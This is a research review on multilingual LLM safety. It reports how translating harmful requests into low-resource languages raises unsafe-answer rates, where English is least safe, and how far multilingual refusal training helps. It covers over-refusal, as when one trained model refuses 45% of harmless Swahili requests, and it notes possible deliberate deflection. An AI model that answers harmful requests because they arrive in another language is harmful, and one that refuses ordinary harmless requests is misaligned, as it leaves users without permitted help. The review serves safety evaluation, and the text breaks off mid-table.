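The bypass rate, the share of requests answered safely in English that get unsafe answers after translation, is a sensible measure of how much an attacker gains by translating a refused request. But it doesn't measure the gap between languages, and it can't show when English is the less safe language. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 English requests unsafely. After translation, 14 of the 70 safe answers become unsafe and 20 of the 30 unsafe ones become safe. The bypass rate is 20%, but the number of unsafe answers has fallen from 30 to 24. Chance can also produce a bypass rate of 20% when there is no gap between languages, if a model answers any request unsafely 20% of the time, whatever the language.

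Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier description of what appears to be the same evaluation, does give the net change. Welo Data sells multilingual testing, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. It reports more than 210,000 answers, or roughly 270 prompts per model and language. Unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points outside English in the worst group of models, by about 15 in a second group, and by 6 to 9 in a third. The rise was less than 6 points in a fourth group, because those models were often unsafe in English as well. The company describes no group that became safer. It published its first results in November 2025, so the models are at least a year old.

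Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families of Africa than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the Indo-European rate were 20%, the rate in the African families would be about 29% to 32%. Word order made no meaningful difference. The company attributes the gap between families to how much data exists for each one.

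But the prompts were machine-translated, and machine translation is likely to be worse in the same languages. Migone acknowledges that the ordering of language families, which was broadly the same for all the models, is confounded with broken translations. The differences between models in that ordering are better supported, since they held up under every control. Every model received the same translated prompts, so a bad translation can't by itself explain why one model did better than another.

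Migone couldn't rank the models reliably. Migone computed the bypass rate from the same answers using three ways of conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. A buyer couldn't use these numbers to choose the safest model for Hausa speakers.

A developer's overall safety score is not a reliable guide to every language, because an average can easily hide a weak one. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high overall rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests while rarely refusing harmless ones. If 1% of such a test were in Zulu and a model failed half of those requests and no others, it would still score 99.5%.

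### Models that fail most often in English

The strongest evidence that the gap can run the other way comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose formula for the probability of a safe answer appeared earlier. They tested 16 closed models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones from each company, at up to four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and on a sample of 300 its labels matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

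In 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the least safe of the ten languages.

| Family | Models | Harmful answers, all languages together | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 4 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

The count of 22 overstates how broad the finding is, because four settings of one model behave much alike. When each model is counted once, English comes last in 6 out of 16, and four of those six are versions of Grok. If languages made no difference, English would come last in about one model in ten, so six is still more than chance would produce. DeepSeek gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its reversal is probably small in percentage points.

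The gap is large for Grok, which did worse in English. Across its 16 configurations, 22.0% of answers were harmful in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the gap came from the eight configurations that answer without reasoning first, where the figures were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the other eight, they were 10.0% and 6.8%. GPT models mostly showed the opposite, more familiar pattern, with Swahili or Javanese as their worst language.

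#### What the fitted formula adds

To estimate the formula's terms from safe and unsafe labels, Zhang and colleagues had to fix a scale. For English, they set the three language terms to zero: the model's adjustment $\delta_{jL}$, the language's difficulty $\gamma_L$ and the prompt's extra difficulty in that language, $\tau_{iL}$. As anchors, they picked 40 prompts whose difficulty varied little between languages, and held their $\tau_{iL}$ close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical penalty that pulled $\tau_{iL}$ towards zero unless the data strongly supported another value.

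The fitted general safety $\theta$ averages −0.36 for the non-reasoning Grok configurations and 0.92 for all configurations. At these values, a prompt of difficulty zero with the average multiplier $\alpha$ of 2.72 would get a safe answer in English 27% of the time from Grok and 92% of the time from the average configuration. Grok's language adjustments are mostly positive, so by this estimate it is somewhat safer in most other languages than in English.

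Adding the same amount to $\gamma_L$ and to every model's $\delta_{jL}$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. We therefore can't determine from the data alone whether Swahili is a hard language for safety or whether all of these models are less safe in Swahili. Only the assumptions built into the fit separate the two explanations. Comparisons between models within a language don't have this problem.

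Zhang and colleagues measured how well different predictors ranked safe answers above unsafe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full formula scored 0.940, while the language's average safety rate alone scored 0.531. Knowing only that a request is in Swahili therefore barely helps predict whether a randomly chosen model in this set will answer it safely. This is partly because Grok and GPT have opposite patterns that cancel out in the average, but the result still counts against the idea that each language has a fixed level of risk.

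#### Did the models understand the requests?

Grok may look safer in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the question. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested two small open models in Indian languages, similarly cautions that its models' apparent robustness in low-resource languages may partly reflect weaker text generation.

Zhang and colleagues checked for incomprehension by having a second model flag signs of it, such as requests for a translation or off-topic replies, in Grok's answers in English and the three low-resource languages. It flagged 4.0% of the answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. Removing these answers raised the rate of harmful answers in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, while the rate in English stayed at 22.3%.

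The order of the languages also counts against the objection. Bengali had the fewest flagged answers of the three and was the safest. If incomprehension caused the low rates, Javanese should have looked safest. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource language, which are hard to explain as failures to understand.

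The audit would miss subtler problems, because it counted any answer that engaged with the content at all as genuine. A model that missed the slang in a request and gave harmless advice would pass. But it's hard to see how such problems would produce refusals.

#### Did bad translations cause it?

Translation quality had little effect on average, explaining only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a particular language. Native speakers rated 945 translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. Together these made up 11% of the rated translations, even though native speakers were supposed to have translated the test set.

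The worst translations tended to make a language look less safe. A higher $\tau_{iL}$ means more unsafe answers than expected, and it averaged 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for well translated ones. In Bengali, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling "medicine", which sounds more innocent and makes a model more likely to help. So if bad translations affected the reversal at all, they probably made it look smaller.

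Translation errors distorted Zhang and colleagues' finding that the largest language-specific gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. They suggest that such concepts may carry over less well between languages than abstract ones. But seven of the fifteen largest gaps come from one prompt, a question about hot-wiring a car that was severely mistranslated into Bengali. Without those seven entries, the average for theft falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, lower than for most other kinds of harm. Weapons and property crime still score fairly high, so the idea may be right, but theft isn't good evidence for it.

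Some prompts were also doubtful as safety tests in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless based on their wording. One of these was a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card, and answering it isn't a safety failure.

#### Does it hold on other prompts?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, the Google-translated test set from *All Languages Matter*. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. They take this as evidence that the reversal isn't limited to Grok on MultiJail.

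That seems right, but the mix of models differs even though the totals match. The second list has eight more GPT configurations than the first and eight fewer Grok ones. So when the prompts changed, half of the Grok configurations stopped being worst in English, and some GPT models started to be. The reversal therefore depends on the combination of model and prompts, and Migone's unstable rankings support much the same conclusion. The XSafety run also took only one answer per prompt, so it is noisier.

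When a model answered the same prompt ten times, it was more likely to give a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English. This inconsistency could change which language counts as least safe. Imagine a model that always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests in English and always refuses the rest. In Bengali it answers 40 of them 30% of the time and always refuses the rest. In ordinary use, its average rate of harmful answers is 20% in English and 12% in Bengali, so English looks worse. But a patient attacker who tries each request ten times will get answers to 20 requests in English and about 39 in Bengali.

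### What the reversal does to the explanations

In the toy formula, weaker comprehension, missing safety training and token fragmentation all lower $g \cdot h$, which reduces refusal. So none of them can explain why Grok refuses more in Bengali than in English. They may still affect Grok, but something else must outweigh them.

That leaves $c$, the pull towards answering, and $b$, the general reluctance to refuse. One or both would have to be weaker in Bengali. This could happen if Grok's developer, xAI, trained it mostly in English to be forthcoming, and the training carried over only partly to other languages. That would still be mismatched generalization, but of the training to comply. On this view, training in English has a weaker effect in other languages, so a model trained mainly to refuse becomes less safe outside English, and one trained mainly to answer becomes safer.

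This is a guess, since xAI hasn't published the data that would confirm it. Zhang and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism, though they mention different targets for helpfulness and safety as one possibility. But the guess fits the split between families better than any explanation in which distance from English can only weaken refusal. It also fits Yoon and colleagues' results, which gave reason to doubt that $b$ is the same in every language.

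The reversal also lends some support to competing objectives, which didn't obviously predict a gap between languages. If the tendency to follow instructions is weaker in languages with less training, this explanation predicts a gap in Grok's direction. It can then account for the GPT models, which fail more often in Swahili and Javanese, only if refusal weakens even faster than that tendency. At least two things probably change between languages, with opposite effects on how often a model fails. A model with no visible gap might have neither change, or both in equal measure.

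Harmless requests would help to test this. The non-reasoning Grok configurations gave safe answers 65% of the time in English and 81% in Bengali. If we treat safe answers as refusals and set $h = 5$ and $g = 1$ in English, a weaker pull towards answering in Bengali would raise refusals of harmless but risky-looking requests ($h = 1$) from about 3% to about 7%. If recognised harm instead had more effect on refusal in Bengali, the rate would rise only to about 4%. The 45 doubtful MultiJail prompts could serve as a first check, since eight configurations answering each prompt ten times gives 3,600 answers per language.

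## Does adding safety training in a language close its gap?

If a model fails in Swahili because its safety training included no Swahili, teaching it to refuse harmful requests in Swahili should fix the problem. Several groups have tried this or something similar. The best-known early attempt mostly failed, but later ones mostly worked. Even then, a few languages barely improved, and one model began refusing far more harmless requests.

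### An early failure

Shen and colleagues started from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had no safety training. They machine-translated English conversations from a public human-preference dataset and combined the versions into one balanced training set in ten languages. Five were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

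They first fine-tuned the model on the translated answers, then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on translated comparisons. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The harmful rate in the table leaves out irrelevant answers. The last two columns include those answers, but the figures are approximate because they are calculated from the averages.

| Version of Llama 2 (all figures in %) | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant answers, high-resource | Relevant answers, low-resource | Harmful share of all answers, high-resource | Harmful share of all answers, low-resource |
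|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 | 26 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned on translated data | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 | 22 | 20 |
| The same, then RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 | 22 | 18 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 | 32 | 21 |

Before safety training, the harmful rates of the two groups were only 3 points apart. Fine-tuning on balanced data widened the gap to 13 points, and in Meta's chat version it is 21. (The paper prints reductions for the high-resource languages that are 3 points too large, apparently because it subtracted from the low-resource starting point.)

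Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining data that contained too little Hausa or Kamba for later training to build on. They reason that a shortage of safety data can't explain a gap that appears even when every language gets the same amount. Two other results support this explanation. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help in the low-resource languages. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%.

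This view persists in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a pretraining bottleneck makes later safety training structurally ineffective in low-resource languages. Its main evidence is the reward-model accuracy of 49–50% that Shen and colleagues found, so this strong general claim rests largely on one experiment with a 2023 model.

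### Is pretraining to blame?

The most direct test of the pretraining explanation, in the same paper, doesn't support it very well. Shen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual data. The harmful rate was 68.2% instead of 70.6% in low-resource languages, and 55.0% instead of 57.4% in high-resource ones, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If a shortage of low-resource text caused the gap, adding such text should have helped the low-resource group more.

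This doesn't refute the explanation either. The low-resource text that Shen and colleagues say ALMA was trained on comes from Flores-200, a translation data set with only a few thousand sentences per language. That may be far too little Hausa to make a difference.

The reward model's failure is also hard to interpret. It may have scored at chance because it couldn't process Hausa, or because translation blurred the differences between better and worse answers, which can be subtle. The translation model was fairly small (1.3 billion parameters). And the failure doesn't explain why RLHF made the fine-tuned model more harmful in both groups, including the languages where the reward model did better than chance. The RLHF run seems to have gone badly in general, so it is weak evidence about any particular language.

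A bigger problem is that even after fine-tuning, about 72% of the model's answers in the low-resource languages were irrelevant. Mismatched generalization is a claim about languages a model can already use, and Llama 2 could barely use these, so the experiment is a poor test of it. When irrelevant answers are counted, Meta's chat version even gave harmful answers less often in low-resource languages (about 21% of requests) than in high-resource ones (about 32%).

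The training raised refusals from roughly 5% to 8% of all answers in low-resource languages, and from 7% to 16% in high-resource ones. This suggests that a model learns less from safety data in a language it handles poorly, but it doesn't show that safety data fails in low-resource languages generally.

Deng and colleagues had more success with a more capable model and much less data. They had ChatGPT write 50 English question-and-answer pairs, 15 about harmful requests and 35 about ordinary ones, and translate them into the nine other languages of MultiJail. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the resulting 500 pairs cut its average rate of unsafe answers outside English from 10.19% to 3.95%. This suggests that shortcomings from pretraining don't make the problem unfixable, since training with only 15 pairs about harmful requests per language removed more than half of it.

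The added training was less effective against deliberate attacks. With a jailbreak instruction added to each request, the unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 60.00%. The main experiment also did not include a model trained only on the English pairs, so it's unclear whether the translations caused the improvement or whether any additional refusal training would have helped in every language.

### How far English data carries

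Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran the missing comparison for twelve European languages. They started with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had removed these models' refusals by deleting the refusal direction from their internal activity. The researchers then trained the models on RefusEU, a data set they built with 2,889 training examples per language. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the refusal without a separate reward model.

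The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, on 1,400 test prompts per language. The low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which are low-resource only compared with languages such as French and German.

| Safety data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
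| None (refusal removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English data alone brought the larger model down from 67.9% to 5.1% across all twelve languages, although Slovenian was still at 19.8% and Slovak at 13.5%. Training on all twelve languages cut those two to 1.5% and 0.7%.

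That run used twelve times as much data as the English-only run, so the amount of data might explain some of the improvement. But training on six high-resource languages, with six times as much data as English alone, only reduced the low-resource average from 9.1% to 5.2%. Doubling that data by adding the low-resource languages brought the average down to 0.8%, so data in the language itself probably mattered for the 70B model.

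The smaller 8B model doesn't fit this pattern. On average, it gave harmful answers 3.5% of the time after balanced training and 2.5% after English-only training, although the paper describes balanced data as best for both model sizes.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. For seven of the eleven other languages, English data worked better than the same amount of data in the language itself. Latvian, for example, fell from 53.9% to 6.2% with English data and to 8.1% with Latvian data. The Latvian data also helped less in other languages, leaving English at 35.0%. This is a milder version of what Shen and colleagues saw, since data in a language the model knows less well was less effective but still worked.

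The English data can't have merely restored refusals that Meta had already trained in many languages, because the 8B model ended up much safer in Slovenian (2.1%) than Meta's own release (33.7%). The test does make the training look more effective than it is, because its prompts came from the same generator and covered the same harm categories as the training prompts. On two outside test sets, every trained version still stayed below 5%, compared with about 20% for the versions without refusals.

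### Languages that training didn't reach

European languages share a lot of vocabulary and mostly one script, so it isn't surprising that refusal carries over between them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, chose more distant languages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean only, then tested them on MultiJail in all ten of its languages. These are the rates of unsafe answers before and after plain fine-tuning:

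| Language | In the safety data? | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 13% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Chinese | Yes | 13% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Korean | Yes | 37% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Thai | No | 17% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Arabic | No | 11% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Italian | No | 11% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Vietnamese | No | 14% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Javanese | No | 9% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
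| Bengali | No | 39% | 16% | 27% | 13% |
| Swahili | No | 46% | 38% | 56% | 51% |

Adding Korean data worked well, at least for Llama, which went from 37% to 2% in Korean. But Thai improved almost as much without any Thai data, while Swahili hardly improved. On a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Swahili improved somewhat, from 58% to 45% for Llama and from 86% to 67% for Qwen, but remained by far the least safe language.

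The Swahili figures are also the least reliable. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a check of 20 answers per language, it agreed with human judges 80% of the time in Swahili and at least 95% of the time in every other language. That much error could shift the 38% noticeably, but it can't explain the difference between Swahili and Thai.

### Training in dozens of languages

The largest of these experiments is in *How I Aligned Your Model*, published in October 2026. Its team replaced the dangerous words in 2,000 harmful English training prompts with labeled blanks. A language model translated these templates, then filled the blanks with harmful or harmless words. This method avoids asking models to translate harmful text, which they often refuse to do. It also produces matched pairs of requests that differ mainly in whether they are harmful.

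The team fine-tuned several open models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, mixed with general instruction data, and then applied DPO. They tested the models on prompts derived from HarmBench in 60 languages, 16 of which weren't in the training data.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Untrained languages, before | Untrained languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
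| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The untrained languages improved nearly as much as the trained ones. Many of them have close relatives in the training data, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But relatedness doesn't fully explain the improvement, because Basque and Georgian have no close relatives there and still improved a lot. In Apertus, an open model family from Switzerland, training reduced the rate from 13.7% to 1.7% for Basque and 1.3% for Georgian.

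Zulu and Hausa are clear exceptions to the averages. In Apertus, Zulu's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and Hausa's from 11.1% to 6.9%. Without them, the average for Apertus's untrained languages would be about 1.4%, very close to the 1.1% for the trained ones.

The team also applied the training to the pretrained version of Apertus, which is close to what Shen and colleagues did with Llama 2. After fine-tuning, this version gave harmful answers to 3.3% of requests on average outside English, and adding DPO lowered that to 1.5%. The earlier study used different data, a different test and different scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But these results make it hard to argue that safety training after pretraining can't work across languages.

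### The cost in harmless requests

*How I Aligned Your Model* measures this cost with its matched harmless requests. The table gives averages outside English.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before | Harmful requests answered, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after fine-tuning | Harmless requests refused, after DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
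| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

The final Apertus and Llama models refuse many more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones, as they should after a real repair. DPO probably kept refusals of harmless requests low, since about 91% of its training pairs for Apertus taught the model to answer a harmless request instead of refusing it.

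Olmo's harmful answers, by contrast, fell by about 19 points, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 17. In Swahili, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, while the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. In the toy formula, this looks more like a fall in $b$, the constant that stops the model from refusing everything, than a rise in $g$, the effect of recognised harm on refusal.

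The figures for harmless requests are probably too high. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked, and when they disagreed, it was often because the softened request still read as harmful. This affects the figures from both before and after training, so it can't explain Olmo's increase.

General ability also fell. Llama's score on a set of school maths problems dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%, and the team thinks the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in may be the reason. Deng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in ChatGPT. As they raised the share of harmful examples in the training data, the model became safer but did worse on two tests of language understanding and common sense. They suspect this was because the refusals were too brief, and suggest training on fuller explanations.

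RefusEU consists entirely of harmful requests, so a model can't learn from it when to answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that exam scores barely changed after training. They mostly measured side effects by looking at fluency and the language of the replies. After English-only training, the 8B model replied in the user's language much less often in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, with drops of nearly 40%. Some of its apparent success in Slovenian may therefore be refusals in English, which are safe but not much use to someone who can't read them.

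The template team also ran MultiJail on a public version of Llama 3.1 that Krasnodębska and colleagues had trained. The model gave almost no unsafe answers in any of the ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't cover. The safety training may have transferred very well, or the model may refuse requests indiscriminately. MultiJail can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains only harmful requests.

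### Did the models already know enough?

Llama 3.1's results in Swahili look like the strongest evidence for mismatched generalization. Safety training in three other languages barely helped in Swahili on MultiJail. When the training covered 44 languages including Swahili, harmful answers in Swahili fell from 16.8% to 2.6% on the HarmBench prompts, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at just under 6%.

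But Swahili is not the only difference between the two experiments. The template study also used far more languages and data, and a different model judged its answers. For the same Llama model on MultiJail, Yang and colleagues' figures for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese average 31%, while the template study's average is 4.3%. Changes within each study are therefore more informative than differences in level between them.

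Yang and colleagues have better evidence that Llama already knew enough Swahili. Their method, LASA, looks for the layer where the model's internal activity depends most on a request's meaning and least on its language. They trained a small classifier on that layer's activity to detect harmful requests, again using only English, Chinese and Korean. When the classifier flags a request, the system adds a note, before the model answers, that the request is harmful and the model should refuse it.

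Averaged over MultiJail and the translated HarmBench, the rate of unsafe answers in Swahili was:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 52% | 71% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.5% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning with the classifier's signal | 19% | 15.5% |

Neither kind of fine-tuning used any Swahili safety data, so the models must have had usable information about harm in Swahili that ordinary fine-tuning had failed to connect to refusal. This is close to what mismatched generalization predicts and hard to reconcile with the view that only more pretraining can help.

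The main weakness of this evidence is that the classifier might flag harmless Swahili requests too. Yang and colleagues show that scores on exam, chat and maths tests held up, but questions on these tests seldom resemble harmful requests, so these tests would reveal only quite severe over-refusal.

Thai and Basque improved without any safety data of their own, so the "missing safety data" doesn't have to be in the language itself. Examples in a few other languages are often enough. The claim that a model's competence in a language can exceed what its safety training covers holds up fairly well for Swahili and Bengali in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Where training in other languages was enough, the claim still describes the model before that training, but the gap was easy to close.

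Adding safety training in a language does not always close its gap. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on safety data in Hausa, Igbo and Kamba, with little effect. In the template study, Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. Olmo may have been too weak in Amharic to give usable answers at first, and the training may have made it able to answer without making it refuse harmful requests. Apertus was trained on the same Amharic data and its rate fell from 31.8% to 1.3%, so neither the language nor the data alone can explain Olmo's result. Whether safety data in Zulu or Hausa would help Apertus is still unknown, because the training included neither language.

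How well a model knows a language probably limits all of these methods. Yang and colleagues found that their classifier detected harm in Swahili more accurately in Qwen models that scored higher on a Swahili exam, though the gains leveled off among the strongest models. The curve they fitted to these results matches them very closely ($R^2 = 0.988$), but this is less impressive than it looks because the curve has three adjustable constants and covers a single model series. However, they report similar patterns for Thai and for the newer Qwen 3 models.

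## Do models fail because they understand the language less well?

A model that understands a language poorly can give more harmful answers because it misses the harm in a request, or fewer because it cannot write anything useful. A study that only counts harmful answers measures the net effect.

If a model refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests, and a share $u$ of its other answers are usable, then

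$$\text{harmful share} = (1-r)\,u$$

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English, and 95% of its other answers are usable. It then gives usable harmful answers to 9.5% of the requests. In another language it refuses only 50%, but just 20% of its other answers are usable, so the share is 10%. The measured harm hardly changes even though the model refuses much less often.

Shen and colleagues called these two effects the "curses" of low-resource languages. A model that understands none of a request normally can't give on-topic help, so if it helps because it failed to notice the harm, it must have understood enough to identify the task but not what is wrong with it.

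### When incapacity looks like safety

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and 50 harmless requests in Somali to test whether the models could use the language at all.

| Model | English: refused / harmful / unclear | Somali: refused / harmful / unclear | Helpful answers to harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|
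| Gemma 2 9B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 30 | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 / 4 / 0 | 25 / 4 / 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 12 / 81 | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 / 17 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 91 | 2% |

Aya gives harmful answers less often in Somali than in English, so it looks safer in Somali if only harmful answers are counted. But it almost never refuses in Somali and can barely answer a harmless question. Gemma is the best of the four models at Somali. It refuses the most, but it also wrote all nine of the harmful answers that Dahir judged to be coherent Somali. Only one person checked the translations and labeled the test of harmless questions, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

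*TukaBench* found the same thing in larger models, using three native speakers of each language to label five models' answers to 50 harmful prompts. The models gave harmful answers most often in Swahili (29%, compared with 22% in both Igbo and Amharic), but they also refused most often in Swahili (62%, compared with 27% in Igbo and 15% in Amharic). Most of the other Igbo and Amharic answers were deflections.

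Some deflections may be deliberate evasion. An automatic judge classified 22% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's English answers as deflections, even though the model understands English.

### Fetching a page in seven languages

In an October 2026 study, Nawal and colleagues measured both what models understood and how they behaved. They tested ten models on 296 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. They count the last four languages as lower-resource because each has at most 1 billion tokens in mC4, a public collection of web text, compared with 24 billion for Hindi. Four of the models were small and open (3 to 14 billion parameters), two were mid-sized and open (27 and 31 billion), and four were closed (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1).

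Each request comes with a link to a page that directly helps with the harmful task. The model first decides whether to fetch the page. If it does, it receives a saved copy and writes an answer, which GPT-4o scores for harm. The model can stop a harmful request at either step. The researchers varied the languages of the request, the page and the reply separately. The results here come from changing only the language of the request, with the page and the system's own instructions left in English.

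The models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and for 67.4% on average in the other languages. When the researchers removed the link and told the four closed models to consult the web, the rate still rose, from 14.9% in English to between 23.9% and 57.9% in the other languages. More than a quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, which the models fetched readily even in English, but the rate also rose in every group of models when those requests were excluded.

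Models might simply use tools more often when a request isn't in English, but harmless requests to summarize the same pages rule this out. The table sets the small models beside the closed ones, whose averages appeared earlier, and adds the toy formula's prediction if a stronger pull towards answering ($c$) had caused the whole change:

| Requests declined (no fetch) | Harmful, English | Harmful, Igbo | Harmless, English | Harmless, Igbo | Harmless, Igbo, predicted if only $c$ rose |
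|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed models | 60.9% | 26.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Four small models | 38.3% | 7.8% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

The small models declined more harmless requests in Igbo than in English, the opposite of the prediction. They also declined harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate. In the toy formula, this means either $h$ (recognition of harm) or $g$ (its effect on refusal) has fallen to about zero, and the refusal rates can't show which.

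### What the models understood

The study's comprehension probe helps answer this question. Models had to summarize each request in English and label it harmful or safe, and GPT-4o judged whether each summary matched the original goal.

The small models recovered 99% of the goals in English, 94% in Chinese and 82% in Hindi, but only 48% in Haitian Creole, 44% in Swahili, 27% in Lao and 10% in Igbo. Bad translations were not the main reason for the low Igbo figure, which was still only 14% for the requests that passed the strictest translation checks. For these models in Igbo, $h$ does seem to be close to zero. The closed models recovered 74% of the goals in Igbo and more than 90% in each of the other three lower-resource languages, so poor understanding can explain much less of their behavior.

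The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini audit the answers that GPT-4o had scored as not harmful, to separate refusals from failures such as misunderstandings, vague answers and broken text. The table combines all these measurements. Its last three columns show shares of the scored answers that followed a fetch and omit a few borderline cases.

| Models and request language | Page fetched | Goals recovered | Harmful answers | Refusals | Failed answers |
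|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, English | 62% | 99% | 64% | 26% | 8% |
| Small, Chinese and Hindi | 76% | 88% | 58% | 26% | 15% |
| Small, lower-resource | 92% | 32% | 53% | 24% | 22% |
| Mid-sized, English | 33% | 100% | 56% | 32% | 5% |
| Mid-sized, Chinese and Hindi | 41% | 97% | 64% | 27% | 5% |
| Mid-sized, lower-resource | 40% | 79% | 63% | 25% | 10% |
| Closed, English | 39% | 100% | 47% | 48% | 3% |
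| Closed, Chinese and Hindi | 44% | 98% | 67% | 28% | 3% |
| Closed, lower-resource | 71% | 88% | 61% | 32% | 5% |

The small models gave fewer harmful answers in lower-resource languages, but they did not refuse more often. Instead, more of their answers failed. Among the answers that GPT-4o scored as not harmful, refusals fell from 70% in English to 27% in Igbo and 23% in Lao. A developer who saw only the harm scores could easily conclude that these models are safer in Lao than in English.

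The closed models' results in Chinese and Hindi are the best evidence against poor comprehension as a general explanation. The models recovered 98% of the goals, almost as many as in English, but harmful answers rose by about 20 points and refusals fell by about the same amount. Something other than misunderstanding the requests must have weakened refusal.

The harm scores cover only requests for which the model fetched the page, and the small models fetched it far more often outside English. With both the fetch and the answer counted, their rate of harmful help rose from 32% of requests in English to between 45% and 51% in the lower-resource languages. These rates leave out the many fetches that ended without a scorable answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fetched the page for all 296 Lao requests but contributed only 69 scored answers. In a comparison of the same requests across languages,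 the rise was statistically clear only in Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole.

#### Harm on understood and misunderstood requests

Nawal and colleagues then matched each probe result to the model's answer to the same request. These are the rates of harmful answers in English and in the lower-resource languages, for the same requests:

| Models | Requests included | Understood | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
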